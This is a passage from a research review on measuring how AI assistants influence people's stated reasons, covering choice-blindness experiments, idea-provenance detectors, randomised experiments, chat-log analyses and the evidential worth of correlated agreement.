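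The same thing can happen with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in Sweden how much they agreed with 12 statements. A hidden slip of paper then came off the page, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The researchers asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

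Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, but 69% of participants accepted at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice the changes. The new arguments can't have led people to their original answers, because those arguments supported the opposite view.

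In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with the kind of work that produces training data. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They did not report the switch in 91% of cases. One annotator compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and was then shown the rejected one, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate and repeated the claim about Lucifer's brightness.

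This annotator took the content of a "human" justification from an AI response on the screen, so annotators can pick up and restate an AI's reasons during the annotation task itself. Banning annotators from using AI tools, as HelpSteer3 did, would not prevent this, because they have to read AI responses to do the task.

People probably noticed more of the switches than the 91% figure suggests. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the annotator mentioned it in the justification, and paid annotators may not bother to object. Overall, 40% of annotators showed some awareness that something was wrong, and some justifications still matched the original choice. Results from political surveys also vary. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that Swedish voters noticed no more than 22% of altered answers. *A massive experiment on choice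 blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, which suggests they retained some trace of their original view.

These experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that every stated reason has an earlier source. A person may come up with a reason only when asked for it, so a developer who finds no sign that an assistant influenced the reason can't conclude that the person held it before being asked.

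### Reading the text

In August 2026, the AI detector Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller confirmed using AI, and the newspaper's opinion editor replied that what matters is whether an article reflects the author's own argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish *prose provenance* (who wrote a text's words) from *idea provenance* (who came up with its content).

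A detector like Pangram uses patterns in the wording to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. When a user restates the assistant's argument in their own words, the detector will probably label the answer as human, which is correct for the wording even though the argument came from the assistant. It can also lead a developer to attribute a person's own reason to an AI, if that person asked an AI to tidy up the grammar. On one set of student essays, version 4 of Pangram flagged 54.6% after a language model had made only minor corrections.

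IdeaLens is a detector for ideas. Its makers faced the problem that nobody has a large collection of texts with reliable labels for who had the ideas, so they used labels for prose and removed the prose:

1. They collected a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled as either wholly human or wholly AI. They left out mixed documents and assumed that in the rest the words and the ideas usually had the same source.
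2. Google's Gemini models turned each document into an outline. Each item names the role that a passage plays and briefly describes its content. For example, one newspaper article begins with an account of a Treasury announcement, followed by an evaluation of how the market reacted.
3. One of the same Gemini models then paraphrased the outlines, because they still contained phrases from the originals. Before this step, Pangram labelled 8.5% of the text in the outlines of human documents as human. Afterwards it labelled only 0.3% that way.
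4. The researchers trained a language model to predict Pangram's original label from the paraphrased outline. With the wording gone, the model had to rely mainly on the content.

They trained a second model, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels, so any difference between the two models comes from the outlines.

To test IdeaLens on AI prose, Rajendhran and colleagues built a dataset called IdeaShift. They took existing documents and had a language model write a series of prompts for each one, from a bare topic to a full outline. Other models then wrote new documents from the prompts. When a person had written the original, IdeaLens flagged as AI 94.9% of the documents written from only a topic, but 6.8% of those written from a full plan. Pangram flagged 92.4% of those same full-plan documents. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at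 every level of detail, so a detailed prompt alone did not keep a document from being flagged.

The test closest to restated reasons uses a dataset called TwiceTold, for which 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from the outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram flagged 8% and ProseLens flagged none.

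General-purpose models can do even better without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a text's ideas and prose separately. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 98% of the stories that people had written from them, and never attributed the ideas in fully human texts to AI. Gemini 4 Argon recognised the AI's ideas in only 30% of the stories. Developers would therefore need to test a particular model before using it this way.

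It is also unclear how far these results carry over from stories to reasons. The outline of a 500-word story specifies many characters and events, each a possible clue. A stated reason may contain a single point, and the justifications in HelpSteer3 are 10 to 50 words long. The story writers also had a plan in front of them as they wrote, whereas a user restating a reason weeks later may keep only its gist.

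Details that people add can also hide an AI's idea. The stories IdeaLens missed generally followed their outlines but contained new events or details about the fictional world. Given the full stories instead of outlines of them, IdeaLens caught only 6%, perhaps because the full text shows more of what the writer added. The user who wrote about "the person in the next bed" made a similar but smaller addition.

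A more basic difficulty is that people can also produce ideas typical of AI. IdeaLens has learned what AI-written documents tend to contain, such as details that would fit any similar subject and claims that ignore drawbacks, but people make general points too. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, studied reviews of scientific papers and found that 44.5% of the points from AI were so general that nobody would need to read the paper to make them, compared with 18% of the points from humans. In a collection with equal numbers of AI and human points, a developer who discarded every general point as AI-generated would therefore be wrong about 29% of them.

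"Everyone should have the same chance" is a general point of this kind. If all 450 users in the hospital example express it equally plainly, a detector that goes by content must either flag them all, and wrongly flag the 100 who needed no AI, or flag none and miss the other 350.

Specific knowledge is better evidence of a human contribution. In the reviews, 28% of human points drew on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of AI points. If a user mentions that her daughter's school once allocated places by lottery, she probably didn't get that from an assistant. But she may have remembered the lottery only after the assistant gave her the principle it illustrates, so the example doesn't show where the principle came from.

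### Comparing a reason with earlier conversations

A developer with a log can compare what a person says now with what the person and the AI each said before. Zou and colleagues used this kind of comparison to label their data. They had language models polish human reviews, or expand a few of a reviewer's criticisms into a full review. GPT-4o then checked each sentence of the result against the human text. It labelled a sentence "human" if its whole meaning followed from that text, "hybrid" if only part of it did, and "AI" if none did. When one text's meaning follows from another's, the relation is called *entailment*.

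The labels broadly match expectations. When GPT-4o had only polished a review, 90.6% of the sentences were labelled human. When it had expanded the reviewer's criticisms, 26.8% were labelled human and 68.8% hybrid. A sentence-level test can therefore recognise a reason that a person and an AI developed together, whereas IdeaLens gives a single result for a whole document. But the labels depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and another judge might distinguish "partly" from "fully" differently.

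A developer could trace a restated reason by comparing it separately with what the user wrote before the assistant raised the point and with what the assistant wrote. Suppose a user first says that people who argue with doctors shouldn't get a bed sooner than anyone else. The assistant replies that a lottery would give every patient an equal chance, and weeks later the user gives a reason about the person in the next bed. If the assistant's message entails that reason and the user's first message entails only part of it, the developer could reasonably label the reason "hybrid".

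If the user's first message had already said that every patient should have the same odds, the assistant in that conversation could have supplied at most the wording. A reason that appears first in the assistant's message is weaker evidence that the assistant supplied it, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely list everything they believe, and the user may already have held that reason.

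Logs are valuable because it is hard to tell where a reason came from without them. Zou and colleagues also trained detectors that saw the scientific paper and the review but not the reviewer's original notes. The detectors' performance fell from about 90 to about 60, where 100 is perfect, after the researchers rewrote the sentences to remove stylistic clues.

Another way to use a log is to measure how much it helps a language model predict the later text. One published score of human contribution works like this. Let I(y) be the model's total surprise at a text y, and I(y | x) its surprise after it has seen the person's prompt x. The score is

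φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

If the prompt reduces the text's surprise from 100 units to 40, the score is 0.6, and 60% of the text supposedly comes from the person. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show that this score can be badly wrong. They asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes add nothing to the news, but they are almost impossible to guess without the prompt and easy to predict with it. For one model, the same articles scored an average of 85% human when the evaluator's prompt included the codes and 15% when it didn't.

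A developer who used the score to measure an assistant's influence would have the same problem. A user who had believed in equal chances for years but borrowed an unusual phrase from the assistant would seem heavily influenced. Another who took the whole argument from the assistant and restated it in plain words would seem much more independent. The entailment test is more suitable because it compares meanings, but the judge still has to recognise the same argument in different words.

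Entailment can't show that one text caused another, so *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes adding a removal test for systems that use a language model to combine many people's contributions into a group statement. The system would divide the statement into clauses and find the contributions most similar to each one. It would then remove a likely source, regenerate the clause and check what changed. If the similarity score and the removal test agreed, we could be more confident that the source had influenced the clause.

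A developer who turns public input into rules for a model could use this method to check where a rule came from. If a rule about equal chances still appears after the developer removes every contribution that mentions them, the model probably supplied it. However, removing one contribution at a time can miss real influence. If 40 people made the same point, the rule will still appear after any one of their contributions is removed, and the developer could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

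Removal works on a language model because a developer can run the model again with different input. A developer can't do this with a person who has already had the conversation, but can still rerun the assistant's side. If the assistant brings up equal chances in most runs even without the user's remark about arguing with doctors, the remark probably didn't prompt it. This helps explain why the assistant made the point, but doesn't show whether the user would have thought of it alone.

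### When different histories leave the same record

Suppose Leila and Marcus both favour a lottery and both write, "Everyone should have the same chance." Leila has thought so since school, but Marcus first considered it last month, when he talked to another company's assistant. The developer has no log of that chat, so its records for the two are identical.

Let c be the AI's contribution to the reason, which is 0 for Leila and 1 for Marcus. Any method that uses only the record has to give both of them the same estimate of c. An estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.1 for Marcus and by 0.9 for Leila. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both, and any other estimate is off by more than 0.5 for one of them.

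Amin and colleagues prove this in general. Many histories may fit the same record, and if the largest and smallest contributions among them differ by D, any estimate will be wrong by at least D/2 for at least one of those histories. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help, and neither does using a more capable model, since it could learn which history is more common but not which one occurred. Their example compares a person who develops an argument and asks a model to polish it with one who pastes in an argument that an earlier model call produced.

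Detection can still be useful, because the proof concerns the worst case. The IdeaLens results show that human and AI ideas differ on average, and a method can be right about most people. In the hospital example, a developer who knows that 350 of the 450 reasons came through the assistant can give each reason a 78% chance of having come through it. That estimate is accurate for the group and may be all the developer needs to correct a total, but using it to throw out Leila's answer would be unfair to her.

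The developer can tell her history from Marcus's only with evidence from outside their answers. If she gave the same reason in a survey before she first used an assistant, the developer can rule out Marcus's history for her. A log of his chat would let the developer rule out her history for him. Amin and colleagues recommend keeping records of the process, such as authenticated logs and revision histories, because these records leave fewer possible explanations of how an answer came about.

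Such records don't capture every way AI can influence a person's reasons. A company may log every conversation with its own assistant but have no record of conversations with a competitor's, or of a friend repeating what an assistant said. An empty log therefore doesn't show that the person reached a reason without AI's help. A dated statement from before the person first used AI is stronger evidence, but the developer must have collected it at the time, and it is too late to do that for most people who already use assistants.

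## Estimating and subtracting AI influence in a deployed system

A developer who can't tell Leila from Marcus may still be able to estimate how many people are like each of them. To do so, the developer compares groups of people whose assistants offered an argument at different rates, works out the influence weight k, and subtracts the assistants' influence from the total.

### Varying what the assistant offers

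Suppose the developer randomly divides users who ask about hospital beds into a high-supply group and a low-supply group. The assistant offers equal chances as a reason in 90% of conversations with the high-supply group and 10% with the low-supply group. Some weeks later, the developer asks everyone for their view and reasons. If 55% of the high-supply group and 15% of the low-supply group cite equal chances, then k is again the difference in citing divided by the difference in offering, or 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

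The developer has to choose at random who hears the argument, because assistants adapt to their users. An assistant could have no influence on anyone, but tell from a question whether the user already believes in equal chances, and offer the argument to exactly those users. Everyone who received the argument would cite it and nobody else would, so comparing the two groups would give k = 1 when the true value is 0. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove more generally that if a system's output is completely determined by what it knows about a person, data from that system can't separate the effect of the output from the effect of the person's own characteristics without further assumptions. Randomness in the output solves the problem, but only if the developer has recorded what each person received.

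Language models already provide some of this randomness, since the same question can get different replies. A developer could rerun the assistant many times on a logged question to estimate how likely it was to give the equal-chances argument, then compare users who were equally likely to see the argument but got different replies. This requires no new experiment, but it can't measure the argument's influence on questions where the assistant always or never gives it.

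The drawback of a deliberate experiment is that the assistant withholds a good argument from some users and repeats it to others more than it normally would. The developer could reduce this problem by using supply rates of 80% and 60%, but if k = 0.5, measuring k with the same precision would then take about 21 times as many people.

Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% takes about 1,100 people per group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 1,850. With supply rates of 90% and 10%, a five-point difference corresponds to a k of only 0.06, so a company with millions of users could easily detect even weak influence.

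The calculation divides by the difference in what the assistant offered, which may be smaller than the difference the developer intended. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, made a similar correction in a trial covering over 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment, but only 17% of those patients used it. The chatbot usually added warnings when it discussed medicines, and access to it lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a reduction of about 27 points among patients who used the chatbot. That figure applies only to people who choose to use a chatbot when they have access to one. Similarly, the value of k from the hospital-bed experiment describes people who ask an assistant about hospital beds, and may not apply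 to the rest of the public.

The developer also has to recognise the argument in people's own words. If the sorting method misses a fifth of the answers that cite equal chances, the two shares fall to 44% and 12%, and k comes out at 0.4.

### Subtracting the influence

Rearranging r = (1 − k)b + ka gives the unaided share:

b = (r − ka) / (1 − k)

With an observed share of 45% and a supply rate of 70%, the unaided share b is 28% if k = 0.4, 20% if k = 0.5, and 7.5% if k = 0.6. Any k above about 0.64 gives a negative share, which is impossible, so a developer who knows nothing about k can conclude only that b is between 0% and 45%.

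An experiment with 1,100 people in each group would narrow this range considerably. If the estimate were k = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.55, which would put b between about 14% and 25%. When the influence is stronger, it is much harder to estimate b this precisely. At k = 0.9, an error of only 0.01 in k produces the same range for b.

Even if the developer knows k exactly, subtraction magnifies the chance error in the observed share. The standard error of b is the standard error of r divided by 1 − k, so it doubles at k = 0.5 and grows tenfold at k = 0.9. With 1,000 answers and k = 0.9, a standard error of 1.5 points in the observed share becomes 15 points in the unaided share. An estimate of 20% would be compatible with a true share between zero and about 50%, and the developer would need 100,000 answers to bring the standard error of the unaided share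 down to 1.5 points.

The result also depends on the formula's assumption that people drop reasons the assistant doesn't mention. If they never do, the formula becomes r = b + (1 − b)ka, and the same experimental results (55% and 15%) imply an unaided share of 10%, not 20%. Researchers can't tell from the two groups which formula is right, because both fit the answers perfectly. They could tell by adding a third group that doesn't use the assistant, since 20% of that group would cite equal chances under the first formula and 10% under the second. A developer also can't withhold an argument and treat what people then say as their unaided view, because the assistant's other arguments may lead people to drop it.

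Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try a similar subtraction on ratings of films and other recommended items. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of people's true ratings and a part due to the recommender. They had no randomised groups, so they relied on assumptions about how the recommender worked, including that its effects were too small to dominate the data. They acknowledge that the true ratings, which they call "a convenient fiction", cannot be recovered without strong assumptions. Like the unaided share, these true ratings also include the influence of friends and advertising. The assumption that influence is limited is the hardest to carry over to restated reasons, because developers most need the correction when influence is strong.

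### Where the estimate goes wrong

People in the comparison group may use other assistants. Suppose the developer withholds its assistant from the group, but 40% of the group ask a competitor's assistant with the same supply rate and influence. Then 30% of the group will cite equal chances, and the developer will mistake this for the unaided share, which is actually 20%. Comparing high-supply with low-supply users is less vulnerable to this error, because both groups probably use other assistants about equally often. But this comparison measures only the influence of the developer's own assistant, so the influence of the others remains in the estimate of b.

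*Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, checked for this problem by adding participants' reported frequency of AI use to its statistical models. Four of the 71 terms in those models crossed a significance threshold, and the results for the main outcomes, such as closeness and over-reliance, still held. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but frequency of use doesn't show which arguments people heard from AI.

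People may also refuse to go without AI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment on experienced programmers (METR, 2026). Its original study in early 2025 had found that AI tools made them 19% slower. In the new study, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though lower pay may also have discouraged them. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The new results suggested that AI made returning participants 18% faster and new ones 4% faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

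A study of stated reasons could have the same bias. If half of users have k = 0.8 and half have k = 0.2, and only the less influenced half agree to give up their assistant, the study will estimate k at 0.2, although the average across all users is 0.5. Varying which arguments an assistant offers avoids this bias, because nobody has to stop using the assistant.

Users in the high-supply group may also repeat the argument to friends in the low-supply group. If those friends then encounter it as often as they would if their own assistant offered it in 30% of conversations, 25% of them will cite it, and k will appear to be 0.375. Assigning whole communities to one group or the other reduces this spillover. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) did this on a small scale, randomly assigning entire discussion groups of four or five people. But people who talk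 to each other tend to give similar answers, so each additional person adds less information. If answers within groups of five have a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs 40% more people.

The hospital trial shows how to test for spread directly. Chen and colleagues randomised doctors as well as patients, so some doctors had no patients with access to the chatbot. Patients without access received similar treatment whether or not their doctor had other patients with access, which suggests that the chatbot's influence did not spread through doctors. But only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, and a more widely used assistant may have more effect on people who don't use it.

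Retraining can let one group's answers affect the other group even if their members never meet. Suppose the developer pools the answers from two equally sized groups, of whom 55% and 15% cite equal chances, and trains one new assistant on the average. Both groups then get the argument in 35% of conversations, whereas separate training would have kept the rates at 55% and 15%. Researchers who study recommender systems call this *symbiosis bias*, and *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of it in a field experiment on a system with millions of users. Keeping each group's data separate prevents this but leaves each model with less data to learn from (*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, 2025). A developer who only wants to estimate k can avoid the problem by not retraining until the experiment is over.

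A single k can also mislead when influence varies between people. Suppose half of users have k = 0.8 and half have k = 0.2, and the deployed assistant offers equal chances in 90% of conversations with the easily influenced half and in 50% with the rest. The averages are still k = 0.5 and a = 0.7, but 51% of people now cite the argument. Subtracting AI influence using these averages gives an unaided share of 32%, but the true share is 20%. The developer would have to estimate k separately for different kinds of user, each with its own sample of perhaps a thousand or more. It would also need separate estimates for different topics, since a value of k for hospital beds may not hold for school places.

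Finally, the assistant's influence may last and change the unaided share itself. Suppose that after a month the unaided share in each group has moved a tenth of the way towards the group's supply rate, to 27% in the high-supply group and 19% in the low-supply group. If the experiment continues, k will seem to have risen from 0.5 to 0.55, because the estimate now combines the assistant's immediate and lasting influence. The developer can measure the lasting part by stopping the conversations and asking both groups again once the immediate influence has worn off. In this example, the groups would still differ by eight points. In the hospital trial, Chen and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a lasting effect. Patients given access to the chatbot were still somewhat more likely to have diagnostic tests in the following months, although the effect on prescriptions faded.

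An experiment also can't undo influence from before it began, so at best it recovers today's unaided share.

### Older text as a baseline

To find out what people thought before they used assistants, a developer could use surveys and other writing from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If 20% of people cited equal chances in a 2019 survey and 45% do now, the developer can use the formula to calculate k = (r − b) / (a − b) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 without running an experiment.

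This attributes the entire change to AI, but events also change people's minds, and the pandemic gave many people a reason to think about scarce hospital beds for the first time. If the share would have risen to 30% without AI, the correct value of k is 0.375. The writers may also differ, since someone who argued about hospital beds on a forum in 2019 probably cared more about the subject than the average user who answers a developer's questionnaire today.

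The developer could try to estimate how much opinion would have changed without the assistant by looking at reasons the assistant seldom offers. If these had also become more common since 2019, something other than the assistant was probably shifting opinion. But the assistant may also affect these reasons, by making others more common and crowding them out. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under other recommenders, and uses a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having none. The predictions were accurate in a simulation, but nobody knows how real users' preferences would have developed under a recommender they didn't use.

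A developer can separate ordinary change from AI influence more reliably by switching the assistant's behaviour back and forth. For example, the assistant could offer "equal chances" as a reason when discussing hospital beds but not school places one month, then do the reverse the next. If people's reasons follow the switches, the assistant is probably responsible, since a general change in opinion wouldn't reverse every month. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests a method of this kind on artificial data and on real data with added feedback. The method detected influence more often when each period was longer, and gave false alarms in up to 20% of cases without influence. Switching would work less well for reasons that people keep after the assistant stops offering them.

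### Looking for the loop in chat logs

People outside an AI company usually can't change how its assistant behaves, but the company does so whenever it updates the model. In their work on lock-in, Qiu and colleagues used these updates to look for the loop in real conversations.

Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on a free website whose users agreed to share them. The version they used covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from software rather than people. Language models then listed the concepts in the remaining conversations, such as "climate change", and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main analysis used only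 these value-laden concepts.

To measure diversity, they arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader clusters further up. For any two concepts u and v, the tree contains a smallest cluster that includes both. If |T| is the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| the size of that cluster, diversity is

D = 1 − log(E[|T| / |T_uv|]) / log|T|

where E is the average over random pairs of concepts in users' messages. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree includes both, D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0. In a tree with a million entries, D is 0.5 if each pair falls in a cluster of 1,000. Unlike a simple count of different concepts, this measure takes into account that "tax cuts" and "tax reform" are closer to each other than either is to "baptism".

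Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether it began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model. For the second test they used a *regression kink design*, which fits separate curves to the data before and after the switch and checks whether the slope changes at that date. Most other influences on what people write about, such as the seasons or the growth of the website, change gradually, so they shouldn't change the slope on that day.

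Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People might have used the two models for different kinds of work, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

The results at updates were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three updates with data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The evidence was weakest for the later GPT-3.5 update, where three alternative analyses showed a smaller downward turn that could be due to chance, and one based on the spread of topics pointed upwards.

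These figures combine all users' messages, so they could change because the website's users changed. Qiu and colleagues therefore also followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether the diversity of each person's messages fell after updates, controlling for time, language, conversation length and other factors. All six versions of this analysis estimated a decline, but only two were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

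The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. They note that other changes over time could still affect the kink test and call for randomised trials.

Even a clear fall in diversity would be only indirect evidence that AI was learning from reasons it had supplied. An update changes many things about a model besides the human data it learned from, including its abilities and its style, and any of these could change what people ask about. Concepts also differ from reasons, since someone who asks for help with an essay on abortion may hold any view of it, or none. The analysis didn't follow any argument from a model to a user and back into training.

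The loop can also operate while diversity rises. When the share of people who cite equal chances goes from 20% to 45%, the probability that two random people differ on whether to cite it rises from 32% to almost 50%. By that measure opinion has become more diverse, even though the assistant caused the whole change. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* found a real case in which a bot added variety by introducing arguments a group had not yet considered.

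Later studies of WildChat give further reason for caution, though they did not repeat the test on value-laden concepts at model updates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users were far from typical. Even among its least active users, about 22% of conversations concerned creative writing, compared with 3.5% among the least active Copilot users. In the Copilot data, individuals changed their habits very little, and most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same is true of WildChat, Qiu and colleagues' analysis of individual users is more important than the rest of their evidence, but it is also weaker.

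Hicke and Tomlinson also counted how many kinds of task and subject each person used the assistant for. Over time, the number fell for Copilot users, rose for less active WildChat users, and did not change significantly for the most active WildChat users. These counts show no general narrowing among WildChat users, but they are compatible with the finding on value-laden concepts, because someone can use an assistant for more tasks while drawing on fewer moral ideas.

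*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Most settled into a few habitual phrasings within a handful of conversations, so a person's messages can become less varied simply because they have found a way of asking that works. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. This suggests that a change of model can alter how people write even if the new model has learned nothing from them. However, the finding concerns wording more than ideas, and it is the opposite of the narrowing that Qiu and colleagues found at model updates.

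A randomised experiment would avoid most of these difficulties, and it would not require an AI company's cooperation. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Researchers could use it to add or remove a particular argument at random, then ask people for their reasons some weeks later.

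## Counting restated reasons without counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 1,000 people write that a lottery is right because everyone gets the same chance, and all of them first heard this from the same assistant. If each had thought of the argument independently, their agreement would be good evidence that it has some force. Because they share a source, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and it may add none beyond what the assistant had already said.

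### Agreement without independence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no expertise should choose between two experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts are on each side can mislead. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so adding more followers doesn't make the guru any more likely to be right. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person is no reason to believe it more if all four are repeating it uncritically.

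The argument is Bayesian. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. Once we know what X believes, learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A blind follower of X agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 if Y adopts only 80% of X's beliefs, as long as Y adopts true and false ones at the same rate (0.8/0.8). Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Even a thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged.

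Y's agreement with X adds evidence for X's claim only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that the reasons still hold.

### People who check before they agree

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that agreement can count even when people depend on each other. *Introduction* (Christensen and Lackey, 2013) describes the assumption she rejects, that several people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Her argument relies on a distinction between two ways of depending on a source. Someone who depends on it *autonomously* assesses how reliable it is, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares its claims with what they already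 believe, while someone who depends on it non-autonomously just repeats it.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains the difference with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answers. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds on any of her answers are 5 to 1. If Chad copies blindly, the odds remain 5 to 1. If he checks each answer and corrects half of her mistakes, an answer they share has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of being right. If Chad had worked alone and been as accurate as Beth, their agreement would have raised the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%. So his checking adds evidence, but less than independent work would.

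Lackey and Goldman disagree less than they first seem to, because a person who tests X's reasons against new objections is depending on X autonomously. Barnett accepts that checking matters but defends the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett measures dependence by how confidently we could have predicted the agreement, so people can be dependent without ever meeting. If millions of people use the same method to tell the sex of a chicken, and nobody ever misapplies it, their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one person's. The same could be true of people who have never used AI but all learned about equal chances from the same schoolbook.

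*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One of Barnett's cases shows how copied agreement can still provide some evidence. If Chad copies Beth only after deciding that she is reliable, his agreement can be evidence that he judged her favourably. Similarly, a user who adopts an argument because the assistant has usually been right provides some evidence about the assistant, but not about that particular argument.

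When one person persuades another, Barnett suggests asking how likely the second person was to accept a sound argument and how likely they were to accept a flawed one. Here, an argument is sound if people would still accept it after hearing the best objections, and flawed otherwise. Ines looked for a flaw in the assistant's argument before she accepted it. If she accepts 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, her agreement triples the odds that this one is sound. Tom accepted a one-sided list without checking it. If he accepts 80% of such lists whether or not they leave out something important, his agreement is no evidence about whether this one does.

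The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that people who hear only one side are often like Tom. A single AI adviser hardly changed participants' accuracy, as we would expect if they were about as likely to accept its false claims as its true ones.

A thousand people like Ines still don't provide a thousand separate checks, because they may all miss the same flaw. Suppose people accept sound arguments 90% of the time. In one flawed argument out of five, the assistant's wording hides the flaw, so people accept that argument 90% of the time too. They accept the other four only 15% of the time. On average, people still accept 30% of flawed arguments, so one person's agreement still triples the odds that an argument is sound. But agreement from two people multiplies the odds by only 4.5, not the 9 that two independent checks would give, and no number of people can multiply them by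 more than 5.

The developer also needs to know how many people heard the argument and did not accept it, which a collection of stated reasons leaves out. In this example, about 900 of every 1,000 people who hear a sound argument accept it. If only 150 of 1,000 accept this one, the developer will still see 150 people repeating it, but the low acceptance rate is strong evidence that the argument is flawed.

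### What 1,000 correlated answers are worth

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no answers. Suppose each of n people has a probability p of saying yes, and any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of one answer is p(1 − p), and the covariance of any two is ρp(1 − p). The average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², so its variance is

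p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent answers it would be p(1 − p)/n. The n correlated answers are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 statements are worth 1,000/100.9, or about ten. The first hundred are already worth nine, and a million would still be worth only ten, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

A correlation of 0.1 can easily arise in the hospital example. Suppose the developer has no record of how often the assistant offered equal chances, and thinks 20% and 80% equally likely. With an unaided share of 20% and k = 0.5, the observed share would be 20% or 50%, respectively. Because the assistant's behavior shifts all the answers together, any two have a correlation of about 0.1. Collecting more answers would show the developer more precisely what people now say, but not how much of it is due to the assistant. If the developer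 knew k and had a log of the supply rate, this correlation would disappear, and the developer could subtract the influence as before.

The effective sample size therefore depends on the question. A developer that only wants to know how many people cite equal chances today has 1,000 independent answers if it chose the people at random.

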